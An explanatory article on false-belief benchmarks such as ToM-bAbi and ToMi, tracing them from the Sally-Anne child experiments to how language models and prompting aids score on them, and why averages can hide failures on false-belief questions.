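# False-belief benchmarks such as ToMi: why language models saturate them and what they leave out

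## What is a false-belief test, and how did it become a test for machines?

A false-belief test is a short story with a question about a character who is mistaken. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the respondent must say where the first character will look for it. Psychologists developed the test in the 1980s to study young children. Since 2017 researchers have also given it to machines as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers used to compare AI systems. One is ToMi, a set of machine-generated stories from Le, Boureau and Nickel's *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019). Language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, now do very well on tests of this kind, but researchers disagree about whether the models track what the characters believe or reach the answers some other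 way.

### Why the belief has to be false

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, to oneself and others, and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The definition goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who were studying chimpanzees. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict what others will do. Their examples of mental states included purpose, knowledge, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking, so belief is only one of many.

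In their first experiment, a chimpanzee named Sarah watched videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she was attributing to the actor a desire for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them. They admitted that she might simply have picked what she would have done in the actor's place, and that this experiment could not show which explanation was right. Sarah and the actor faced the same situation, and the actor had no false beliefs about it.

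When a character's belief matches the facts, a respondent can predict what the character will do without considering the belief. Suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and it stays there. A respondent who ignores Sally and only reports where the marble is will correctly predict where she looks. If someone moves the marble without Sally knowing, that respondent will answer incorrectly. Bloom and German (2000) therefore describe the false-belief case as the more robust test, because passing it shows an understanding that the mental state, rather than the state of the world, causes the action. True-belief questions are still useful as a check, because without them a respondent could pass by always naming the place where the object started.

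### The Sally-Anne test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first version for children in 1983, with a boy called Maxi who loses track of his chocolate. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted it into the simpler form that became standard. An experimenter acts out the story with two dolls. Sally puts her marble in her basket and goes away. Anne takes the marble out and hides it in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks:

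- the belief question: "Where will Sally look for her marble?" (the basket)
- the reality question: "Where is the marble really?" (the box)
- the memory question: "Where was the marble in the beginning?" (the basket)

Only the belief question concerns Sally's mind. The reality and memory questions are controls. A child who missed Anne's move thinks the marble is still in the basket, and will answer "the basket" to the belief question without considering Sally. The experimenter uses the reality question to identify these children, whose correct answers don't show that they understand her belief. A child who has forgotten where the marble started cannot give the right answer even if they understand Sally, so the experimenter uses the memory question to avoid mistaking forgetting for a failure to understand her. Before the story began, the experimenter also checked that each child could tell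 the dolls apart.

All 61 children in the experiment answered every control question correctly. Of the 27 typically developing children, whose average age was four years and five months, 23 passed the belief question on both trials, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed both times, and all 16 pointed to where the marble really was. On the second trial the marble ended up in a third place, the experimenter's pocket, and these children pointed to the pocket. This rules out both a preference for one location and contrariness as explanations for their errors.

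A harder objection is that the belief question may just be more difficult than the control questions, so a child could fail it for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990 that meets this objection. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of a ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child must say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but it involves no mind. A child who answers correctly about the photograph but incorrectly about Sally's belief has a problem with beliefs in particular.

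Children typically begin to pass at about four. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children up to about 41 months did worse than chance because they consistently named the object's real location. Children were right half the time at 44 months and did better than chance from 48 months. It made no measurable difference whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he thought or what he would say. But when the story made clear that someone had moved the object to trick its owner, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.9, enough to take a group of children from 50% to 66%.

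### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes, and higher orders add further layers. Premack and Woodruff estimated that about four levels of embedding are enough to make humans uncomfortable.

Perner and Wimmer tested second-order belief in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van. John and Mary see the van in the park, and the ice-cream man says he will stay there. Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't know that they met. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream.

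The correct answer is the park. A child who reports where the van is will say the church, and so will a child who considers only Mary's own belief, because Mary knows the van has moved. To answer correctly, the child has to work out what John mistakenly thinks Mary believes. A control question checks that the child knows Mary has heard the news. Perner and Wimmer found that children of six and seven could manage the task, about two years after they pass the Sally-Anne test. A computational modelling study, *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks Are Due to First-Order Theory of Mind Strategy Selection*, suggests that five-year-olds go wrong by answering from Mary's belief instead of John's belief about it.

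### From dolls to reading tasks

The machine versions took their format from bAbI, a collection of 20 synthetic reading tasks that Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook published in 2016. None of the tasks dealt with beliefs. In a typical item, Mary goes to the bathroom, John moves to the hallway, Mary travels to the office, and the question is where Mary is. A program writes the stories from a small stock of people, objects and verbs, so researchers can produce thousands of them for training, each with its correct answer.

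bAbI is also an early case of saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its attainable maximum that it no longer tells them apart. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, already considered bAbI too simple, since existing models failed only one or two of its 20 tasks. The usual response is to build something harder, and Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe several rounds of this among tests of reading and language understanding, with newer models quickly saturating the replacements too.

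Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017), in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, rewrote the Sally-Anne story as a bAbI item. They tested the end-to-end memory network, a model that solved most of bAbI. It stores each sentence *i* of a story as a vector *m*ᵢ, turns the question into a vector *u*, and gives each sentence the weight

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*·*m*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*·*m*ⱼ)

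The network gives most of the weight to stored sentences that match the question well, then computes its answer from the question and a weighted sum of the stored sentences. The calculation does not record which characters were in the room for the event each sentence describes.

Grant and her co-authors wrote three kinds of training story. In the first, the text states Sally's belief and the question is where she searched. In the second, the text describes actions and the question is what she believes. The third follows the Sally-Anne test, so the text describes actions without mentioning Sally's belief and the question is where she searched. They trained the network on 15 mixtures of these stories, then tested it only on the Sally-Anne form, in a true-belief and a false-belief version. To succeed, it had to answer every question correctly in both versions.

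In the most instructive failure, a network trained on stories that state Sally's belief passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief test. Grant and colleagues concluded that it had apparently learned to find the sentence containing both Sally and a container, and to answer with that container. In the false-belief story, that sentence is "Sally placed the milk in the pantry", and the pantry is the correct answer. The true-belief story contains the same sentence, but Sally then watches Anne move the milk to the fridge, so answering "pantry" is wrong.

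Training the network on separate stories about how actions lead to beliefs and how beliefs lead to actions did not help either, because it failed to chain the two. Even when the training stories had exactly the form of the test, half with true beliefs and half with false ones, its median score was only about 55% on each version.

The researchers then gave the network a separate memory for each character, plus one for the whole story, and specified which sentences each character had witnessed. Accuracy rose under every kind of training and came close to perfect when the training included all three kinds of story. The improvement is less impressive because, as Grant and colleagues acknowledged, the network was given the information about who saw what, and working that out is a large part of solving a Sally-Anne story.

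### Second-order questions and controls for machines

The 2017 test covered only first-order belief, and Nematzadeh and colleagues added second-order belief, memory questions and reality questions. Each of their stories starts with Anne and Sally in the kitchen and the milk in the fridge. In the true-belief story, Anne moves the milk to the pantry while Sally watches. In the false-belief story, Sally leaves before the move. The second-order story continues from there, with Anne leaving the kitchen and Sally returning. All containers are assumed to be transparent, so Sally sees the milk in the pantry, but Anne does not know that Sally has seen it. Crossing the three stories with four questions gives twelve combinations.

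| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: where will Sally look for it? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order: where does Anne think Sally searches for it? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

"Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering" made two datasets out of this material. In ToM-easy, each story contains a single episode of this kind. In ToM, several episodes follow one another, and a model must pick out the relevant one. The paper tested the memory network and its extension with one memory per character, along with two other models that did well on bAbI. These were the recurrent entity network, which keeps a running record of each person and object, and the relation network, which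 compares sentences in pairs. It also tested the models with noise, by adding irrelevant sentences at random places in the test stories. To succeed, a model had to reach 95% accuracy across the whole set of tasks. The best version of each model scored as follows.

| Model | ToM-easy | ToM-easy with noise | ToM | ToM with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 100% | 90.3% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
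| One memory per character | 100% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Recurrent entity network | 100% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% |
| Relation network | 100% | 87.8% | 94.3% | 76.8% |

All four models solved ToM-easy, but none reached the passing threshold on ToM. The relation network came closest, but its accuracy fell by more than 17 points when the stories included a few irrelevant sentences, which suggests it wasn't following them. The memory network averaged 82% on ToM but was right only 17.3% of the time on the first-order question about false-belief stories, the classic Sally-Anne question. Shrinking its memory from 50 sentences to 10 raised its accuracy on that question to 97.5%. The smaller memory held two episodes at most, so it left out most of the distracting material.

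Unlike children, the memory network usually got the second-order question right and often failed the first-order one over repeated training runs on ToM-easy. Nematzadeh and colleagues suspected that this was due to how the answers were arranged. As the first table shows, the second-order answer is the fridge in both stories that involve a false belief, while the first-order answer is the fridge in one and the pantry in the other. The network therefore has to tell two very similar stories apart only for the first-order question. To check this, the researchers made the first-order answers the same in both stories, even though this made some of them wrong. The median accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The difficulty of a question for this network therefore depended on how many story types it had to tell apart, and little on the number of layers of belief. Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues drew a similar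 conclusion from the network's attention weights in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, equating its success on these questions with classifying the type of task.

Nematzadeh and colleagues presented their dataset as a diagnostic tool and warned that good performance on toy tasks like theirs would not be enough to show reasoning. The dataset included the memory and reality questions from the child experiments, but no control like Zaitchik's photograph task. A year later, Le and colleagues grouped the 2017 and 2018 question sets under the name ToM-bAbi. They built ToMi to replace them after finding that a few rules about word order were enough to answer every question without any information about the characters.

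## How does ToMi build its stories and score the answers?

Le and colleagues started from the requirement that a test of theory of mind should be impossible to solve without some information about the characters. They had in mind Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the reactions of the people around it. To check whether ToM-bAbi met this requirement, they wrote their word-order rules as a short program.

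### Solving ToM-bAbi without the characters

The program searches the question for a keyword and uses it to choose a rule. The rule then finds the answer from the order of the sentences in the story.

| Keyword | Question type | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "beginning" | memory | the location in the first sentence that mentions the object |
| "really" | reality | the location in the last sentence that mentions the object |
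| "look" | first-order belief | the location in the last mention of the object before the last "exited" |
| "think" | second-order belief | the location in the last mention of the object before the first "exited" |

If nobody exits after the sentence that first places the object, both belief rules give the object's last location. The keywords are reliable because ToM-bAbi words each type of question in only one way, using "look" in the first-order question and "searches" in the second-order question.

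The second-order false-belief story about Anne, Sally and the milk runs as follows:

1. Anne enters the kitchen.
2. Sally enters the kitchen.
3. The milk is in the fridge.
4. Sally exits.
5. Anne moves the milk to the pantry.
6. Anne exits.
7. Sally comes back in.

The program answers all four questions correctly. For the memory question, it takes the first mention of the milk, in sentence 3, and answers "fridge". For the reality question, it takes the last mention, in sentence 5, and answers "pantry". For the first-order question (where Sally will look), it takes the last mention before the last exit. That exit is in sentence 6 and the mention is in sentence 5, so it answers "pantry". For the second-order question (where Anne thinks Sally searches), it takes the last mention before the first exit. That exit is in sentence 4 and the mention is in sentence 3, so it answers "fridge".

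The program's first-order answer is right by accident. Sally will look in the pantry because she came back and saw the milk there, but the program answers "pantry" because someone, in this case Anne, left after the move. The program doesn't use the names, so it would give the same answer if every name in the story were blank.

This works across the whole dataset because Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote each type of story from one fixed template. Nobody exits in a true-belief story. A false-belief story has one exit, before the move, and a second-order story has another after it. The position of the word "exited" therefore identifies the type of story, which determines the answer. A rule like this is a shortcut, meaning it gives correct answers on a dataset without the ability the dataset is meant to test.

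Le and colleagues also retrained three of the networks from the 2018 study on the harder ToM-bAbi set. All three scored between 90% and 95%, somewhat better than before, perhaps because of more careful tuning. Most of the remaining errors were on memory questions. The memory network got 98.6% of first-order questions and 95.3% of second-order questions right but only 71.9% of memory questions, because the stories were long enough that the first mention of the object could fall outside its memory. By 2019, networks had almost solved the belief questions in ToM-bAbi. They were capable of learning the rules, whether or not they had, so their scores were no longer good evidence that they tracked anyone's beliefs.

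### One random generator for every story

ToMi replaces the three templates with a single random procedure, which Le and colleagues set out in a supplement to their paper. The two main characters are a mover, who moves the object, and an observer, who may or may not see it moved. The program builds a story as follows:

1. It draws two rooms, an object, two containers and two characters. The object and both containers are in the main room.
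2. It decides at random which character is the mover and which is the observer, and separately who comes in first.
3. Both characters enter the main room, and a sentence places the object in the first container.
4. The program decides whether the observer will change location once or twice. For one change, it puts the observer's exit and the mover's action in random order. For two changes, it shuffles the mover's action together with the observer's exit and the observer's next entrance, which may be into the main room or the other room. If that entrance comes last, a coin flip decides whether the mover leaves just before it.
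5. It inserts distractors at random places. A third character may enter one of the rooms, may enter and leave again, or may not appear at all. There may also be one or two sentences about what a character likes or dislikes.

As it writes the story, the program records what each character believes and what each believes about the other's belief. Le and colleagues call this record an oracle and use it to classify the finished story as true belief, first-order false belief or second-order false belief. A character who comes back to the main room learns where the object is, as in ToM-bAbi.

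The orders of events are not equally common. If every random choice in the published procedure is equally likely, the core stories divide up like this:

| Order of events | Type of story | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Move, observer exits | true belief | 6/24 |
| Observer exits, move | first-order false belief | 6/24 |
| Move, observer exits, observer enters either room | true belief | 4/24 |
| Observer exits, observer returns, move | true belief | 2/24 |
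| Observer exits, observer enters the other room, move | first-order false belief | 2/24 |
| Observer exits, move, observer enters the other room | first-order false belief | 2/24 |
| Observer exits, move, observer returns to find the mover still there | true belief | 1/24 |
| Observer exits, move, mover exits, observer returns | second-order false belief | 1/24 |

Of every 24 raw stories, about 13 have true beliefs and only about one involves a second-order false belief. The program corrects this imbalance by rejection sampling. It generates a story, checks its type, and discards the story if it already has enough of that type. It stops when it has equal numbers of all three types.

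The observer exits in all of these orders, so the word "exited" no longer identifies the stories with a false belief. The position of the exit is also a less reliable clue, because an observer who leaves before the move may return in time to see it, and the character who exits may be an unrelated one.

This variety is limited. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, count six kinds of sentence in ToMi, each with set phrasing, which the generator combines in a finite number of orders. A model trained on thousands of these stories can learn the orders. Sclar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, on 6,000 ToMi examples. It scored 98.5% on ToMi, but 51%, 68% and 32% on three sets of stories that arranged the same kinds of sentence in new ways.

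### Carter, Abigail and the potato

In one of Le and colleagues' example stories, Oliver dislikes the kitchen. Carter and Abigail go onto the porch. The potato is in a green suitcase. Abigail leaves the porch and enters the hall. Carter moves the potato to a green envelope. Then Oliver enters the hall.

In this story, the porch is the main room and the hall is the other room. Carter is the mover and Abigail is the observer. Oliver is a distractor, and his opinion of the kitchen is irrelevant. Abigail leaves the porch and enters the hall before Carter moves the object, which makes this a first-order false-belief story.

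ToM-bAbi has only one question for each story it generates. ToMi has six, and they cover both characters:

| Question | Answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the potato really? | envelope | Carter put it there, and nobody moved it afterwards. |
| Where was the potato at the beginning? | suitcase | This is where the story first places it. |
| Where will Abigail look for it? | suitcase | She last saw it there and was in the hall when Carter moved it. |
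| Where will Carter look for it? | envelope | He moved it himself. |
| Where does Carter think Abigail searches for it? | suitcase | He saw her leave before he moved it, so he knows that she missed the move. |
| Where does Abigail think Carter searches for it? | suitcase | She doesn't know about the move, so she expects him to look where they both last saw it. |

For one of these answers, the reader has to infer that the suitcase was on the porch, where Abigail could see it, from the fact that Carter later took the potato out of it there. Arodi and Cheung (2021) found in *Textual Time Travel* that the released dataset gives the wrong answer to some questions of the last kind.

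The program that solved ToM-bAbi gets this story's memory and reality questions right, along with three of the four belief questions. Abigail is the only character who leaves, so for every belief question the program takes the last mention of the potato before she left and answers "suitcase". That answer is wrong only for the question of where Carter will look.

Adjusting the rules can't fix this if they still ignore names. The questions "Where will Abigail look for it?" and "Where will Carter look for it?" differ only in the name, so a rule that ignores names must give both the same answer, but the correct answers are different. ToM-bAbi never exposed this problem because its first-order question was always about the character in Sally's role.

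Le and colleagues noted that a longer list of rules could solve ToMi, but the rules would have to take the characters into account. Arodi and Cheung built something close to this into one of their models. For each character, the model finds the sentence in which that character leaves for good, or the end of the story if the character stays or comes back. It answers a first-order question using what it had stored at that point. For a second-order question, it uses what it had stored at the earlier of the two characters' points. In the Carter and Abigail story, Abigail's point is her exit and Carter's is the end of the story, and the procedure answers all four belief questions correctly.

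The same procedure gives the wrong answer for the seven-sentence milk story. Sally comes back, so her point is the end of the story, and Anne's is her exit in sentence 6. By then the milk is in the pantry, but the correct answer to where Anne thinks Sally searches is the fridge. Knowing when each character left for good is enough for many ToMi stories, but some also require working out which events one character knows the other has seen.

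### Joint accuracy

The usual way to score a test like this is average accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The old rules give the right answer to five of the six questions about Carter and Abigail, an average accuracy of 83%, although they don't distinguish between the two characters.

Le and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, joint accuracy, which counts a story as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly. For a set of stories *S*,

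AccJ(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σₛ Πᵢ 1(*â*ₛᵢ = *a*ₛᵢ)

Here *a*ₛᵢ is the correct answer to question *i* about story *s*, and *â*ₛᵢ is the model's answer. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The product over the six questions is 1 only if all six answers are correct. Summing these products and dividing by |*S*|, the number of stories, gives the share of stories with all six answers correct. The old rules score 0 on the Carter and Abigail story.

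The measure serves the same purpose as the control questions in the Sally-Anne test. A correct answer about Abigail's false belief means little if the model also answers that the potato is still in the suitcase. In ToM-bAbi, each question was about a different story, so the scores would not have shown whether a model had improved on false-belief questions by getting worse at reality questions.

Joint accuracy can be low even if a model has no particular trouble with beliefs. A model that had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, with independent errors, would get all six right for only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of stories. To find out where a model fails, one has to look at its accuracy on each type of question.

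### The results in 2019

Le and colleagues tested the old rules, the memory network, the relation network and the recurrent entity network (EntNet) on ToMi. The networks predate today's large language models, and the figures are of historical interest.

| | ToM-bAbi, easy set (average) | ToM-bAbi, harder set (average) | ToMi (average) | ToMi (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 36.5% |
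| Memory network | 100% | 90.7% | 77.2% | 44.3% |
| Relation network | 100% | 94.4% | 86.0% | 57.4% |
| EntNet | 100% | 94.9% | 90.6% | 66.8% |

The best network's average accuracy on ToMi was 90.6%, only about four points lower than on the harder ToM-bAbi set. That looks like a good result, but the network failed a third of the stories on joint accuracy. The memory network matched the old rules on average accuracy but was almost eight points ahead on joint accuracy.

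The breakdown by type of question is much worse for the networks than either of these figures:

| Question | Memory network | Relation network | EntNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 98.90% | 99.90% | 100% |
| Reality | 93.39% | 100% | 100% |
| First-order, true belief | 85.45% | 96.42% | 94.29% |
| Second-order, true belief | 82.67% | 95.37% | 85.08% |
| First-order, false belief | 12.62% | 10.40% | 54.95% |
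| Second-order, false belief | 17.27% | 17.81% | 36.55% |

The object is only ever in two containers, so guessing between them at random would get about half of the false-belief questions right. EntNet did barely better than chance on first-order questions and worse on second-order ones. The other two networks did far worse than chance.

The average could hide this because false-belief questions are a small part of ToMi. Their share follows from the scores. The memory network was right on 85.45% of first-order questions about true beliefs, on 12.62% of those about false beliefs, and on 70.72% of all first-order questions. If *x* is the share that involves a false belief, then

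85.45(1 − *x*) + 12.62*x* = 70.72

which makes *x* about 20%. The same calculation for second-order questions gives 27.5%. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, went through the released test questions and counted 550 with the label "ToM" among 1,998 second-order questions, which is also 27.5%. Four of the six questions about each story concern beliefs, so false-belief questions are only about 16% of the total. The program balances the types of story, but even a false-belief story comes with several questions that have nothing to do with a false belief.

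A respondent with no notion that anyone can be mistaken might name the first container when the question contains "beginning" and the object's real location otherwise. It would get every false-belief question wrong and every other question right. Its average would be about 84%, better than the memory network and only two points behind the relation network, whose scores in the table look a lot like this respondent's. Three-year-olds make the same mistake on the false-belief question in the Sally-Anne test. Joint accuracy would give the respondent no credit for any story that includes a false-belief question.

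In the version of ToMi that Arodi and Cheung regenerated with corrected answers, the share of false-belief questions is higher, at 24% (1,460 of 5,994 test questions), so the same respondent would average about 76%. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for two rules: name the final container if the question contains "really" or "now", and the first container if it contains "beginning". Taken literally, these rules cover only the memory and reality questions, which are a third of the dataset, so the 75% presumably also counts belief questions for which the final container happened to be right. ToMi's random stories protect against the rules that solved ToM-bAbi, but reporting only an average score removes much of that protection.

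EntNet's 2019 scores by question type average about 86%, but the paper reports an average of 90.6% without explaining the difference. Arodi and Cheung later found that some of the dataset's answers to second-order questions were wrong. When they trained EntNet on the corrected dataset, it got 68% of first-order and 89% of second-order false-belief questions right. EntNet's weakness on first-order false beliefs seems real, but its 2019 score of 36.55% on second-order ones probably understates its ability.

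Le and colleagues concluded from EntNet's lead over the other networks that keeping an explicit record of the state of the world helps with false beliefs. They wrote that a model that solved ToMi would show some ability to reason about first- and second-order false beliefs, but in synthetic stories with very simple language. In real text, it would also have to work out whom a pronoun refers to, interpret ambiguous words and use common sense. They therefore regarded solving ToMi as only a prerequisite for a fully functional theory of mind, which researchers would eventually have to test in real-world situations.

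## How close are language models to the ceiling on ToMi?

Since 2024, several systems built on language models have answered between 98% and 100% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly. Most of them had help, for example from a program that cuts the story down to what one character saw. The systems usually do worse on true-belief questions. The papers that report these scores also use average accuracy instead of the joint accuracy that Le and colleagues proposed. Whether ToMi is saturated depends on which questions are counted and how much help the model gets.

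### GPT-3 and GPT-4 without help

The 2019 networks had trained on thousands of ToMi stories. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), Sap, Le Bras and colleagues instead tested GPT-3, which had learned from general text. Each prompt contained between 2 and 24 solved examples, followed by a new story and question. The researchers counted whichever of the two containers the model gave the higher probability as its answer. Davinci, the largest version, got 90–100% of the memory and reality questions right, but never more than 60% of the belief questions, where guessing would give 50%.

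With only a few examples, Davinci tended to name the container mentioned last. That answer is correct only when the character knows about the move, so accuracy rose on true beliefs and fell on false ones. More examples weakened this tendency, but Davinci then did about equally badly on both.

In March 2023 Sap and colleagues added results for newer models on a random sample of 400 questions. This time the models saw no solved examples and were given the two containers as options. GPT-4 got 59% of the belief questions right.

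*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 1,000 questions, also with two options, and broke the scores down by question type. GPT-4 answered the questions directly, then with an instruction to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), and then with SimToM, the paper's own method.

| Question | Direct | Step by step | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and reality | 100% | 100% | 100% |
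| First-order, true belief | 99.5% | 84.5% | 92.5% |
| First-order, false belief | 2.0% | 63.0% | 95.0% |
| Second-order, true belief | 82.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% |
| Second-order, false belief | 49.0% | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| All | 66.5% | 74.4% | 87.8% |

GPT-4 failed 98% of the first-order false-belief questions, the classic Sally-Anne case, when asked directly. There were two containers to choose from, so it was nearly always naming the object's real location, as three-year-olds do. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved its accuracy on false beliefs, but also made it attribute false beliefs to characters who had none. Its accuracy on second-order true beliefs fell by more than half.

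### Giving the model one character's view

SimToM uses two prompts. In response to the first, the model lists the events a particular character knows about, given three rules: characters know what they do themselves, they know everything that happens in a room while they are in it, and they know nothing that happens there after they leave, unless they come back. The second prompt contains only the listed events, followed by the question.

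In the story of Carter and Abigail, the first step should remove Carter's move from Abigail's list. The list then places the potato only in the suitcase, so even a model that can't reason about beliefs would answer "suitcase".

Some of the benefit may come from the rules about how ToMi's world works. Wilf and colleagues tested this by adding the rules to the ordinary prompts for GPT-3.5, an older model. They concluded that the rules made no difference, and overall accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose only from 64.1% to 66.6%. But accuracy on false beliefs rose from 34% to 78.75%, close to the 81% that GPT-3.5 reached with SimToM, while accuracy on true beliefs fell from 77.5% to 48%. The rules seem to have pushed the model towards false-belief answers even when the belief was true.

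GPT-3.5 had more trouble identifying what the character knew than answering the question from that information. When four paid annotators filtered the story down to what the character knew, the model's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 81% to 96%.

SimToM also filters the story for only one character, the first one named in the question. In "Where does Carter think Abigail searches for it?", that character is Carter. He saw the move himself, so the filter removes nothing important, and the model still has to work out what Abigail missed. This may be why GPT-4 with SimToM got 93.75% of first-order questions right but only 75.75% of second-order ones.

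Sclar and colleagues had already written a program, SymbolicToM, to do this work. It keeps a separate graph, a network of facts such as "the potato is in the suitcase", for each character's beliefs and for each character's beliefs about another character's beliefs. When something changes, the program identifies the witnesses, who are the characters in the place where it happened, and updates a graph only if every character in that graph's chain of beliefs was a witness.

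No one else sees Carter move the potato, so only the graph of his own belief changes to "envelope". The graphs for Abigail's belief, for Carter's view of her belief and for her view of his all keep "suitcase". To find out where Carter thinks Abigail will search, the program picks the matching graph, gives the model the sentences behind it and asks "Where is the potato?" This method raised GPT-3 Davinci's average accuracy across question types by 38 points, to 92%. But the model no longer had to answer a question about belief, so the score mostly reflects how well the program tracks beliefs.

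Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMETOM*, numbered the sentences of each story as points in time and had the model list what each character was aware of at each point. For second-order questions, a tool found the times that both characters witnessed and turned the question into a first-order one about that period.

This gives the right answer for the seven-sentence milk story, where the rule based on when each character left for good failed. Anne and Sally were last in the kitchen together just before Sally left, when the milk was still in the fridge, so Anne thinks Sally will search the fridge. On a set of second-order questions, the tool raised GPT-4's accuracy from 79% to 95%.

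Hou and colleagues used the same 1,000 questions as Wilf and colleagues, so their results are directly comparable. GPT-4 with TimeToM got 96% of the questions right overall and 98.75% of the false-belief questions. The published averages imply that it answered every memory and reality question correctly and made 35 of its 40 mistakes on true-belief questions.

*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits the task differently. In its method, PercepToM, the model lists who perceived each sentence, and a simple text-matching step deletes the sentences that the character in question missed. The deletion matters more than the list. When GPT-4 Turbo was given a correct list of who perceived what along with the whole story, it got 72.3% of false-belief questions right. When the researchers used the same list to delete what the character had missed, it got 99.3% right.

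### The scores side by side

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reprints scores from an earlier paper for several *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The scores are for ParaphrasedToMi, a variant of ToMi in which Sclar and colleagues used GPT-3 to reword the set phrases. The table below shows these scores alongside the others, all as shares of individual questions answered correctly. The true-belief figure for TimeToM and the averages for Jung and colleagues were calculated from their other published numbers.

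| Source | Model and method | False belief | True belief | Average | Questions in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-3 Davinci, solved examples | – | – | 60% at best | belief |
| Sap and colleagues, 2023 addition | GPT-4, direct | – | – | 59% | belief |
| Sclar and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3 Davinci, SymbolicToM | – | – | 92% | all types |
| Wilf and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, direct | 25.5% | 90.8% | 66.5% | all types |
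| Wilf and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, step by step | 74.3% | 61.8% | 74.4% | all types |
| Wilf and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, SimToM | 87.8% | 81.8% | 87.8% | all types |
| Hou and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, TimeToM | 98.8% | 91.3% | 96.0% | all types |
| Jung and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o, direct | 90.4% | 64.2% | 77.3% | belief |
| Jung and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o, step by step | 98.7% | 73.4% | 86.1% | belief |
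| Jung and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, PercepToM | 100% | 82.4% | 91.2% | belief |
| Jung and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, PercepToM | 93.7% | 96.3% | 95.0% | belief |
| *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, 2026 | GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% | belief, reworded |
| same | DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% | belief, reworded |
| same | o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% | belief, reworded |
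| same | o1-preview (reasoning) | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% | belief, reworded |
| same | o1, high effort (reasoning) | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% | belief, reworded |

OpenAI's reasoning models score almost perfectly on false-belief questions and very poorly on true-belief questions. o1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36% of the true-belief questions. Those correct true-belief answers show that it wasn't simply naming the object's first container every time, but its perfect false-belief score is weak evidence that it could tell the two cases apart.

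These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and ToMi scores for newer ones are hard to find. In 2026, You et al. tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on other benchmarks, but they only audited ToMi's questions and answers.

### Why the averages are not comparable

The biggest problem is the mix of questions. False-belief questions make up about 16% of the original test set, but Wilf and colleagues drew equal numbers from each of ten question types, which raised that share to 40%. A model that got only the false-belief questions wrong would therefore average 60% on their sample, compared with about 84% on the original test set.

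GPT-4's scores can be converted to the original mix. A third of those questions concern memory and reality, a third are first-order (20% of them about false beliefs) and a third are second-order (27.5% about false beliefs). For the direct prompt, the average becomes

(100 + 0.8 × 99.5 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.725 × 82 + 0.275 × 49) / 3 ≈ 84.3

The same calculation gives 77.3% for step-by-step reasoning and 88.9% for SimToM. SimToM's lead over the direct prompt shrinks from 21 points to less than 5, and step-by-step reasoning now scores below the direct prompt instead of above it. The conversion is rough because Wilf and colleagues used corrected stories, but GPT-4's answers are the same in both cases and only the weighting differs.

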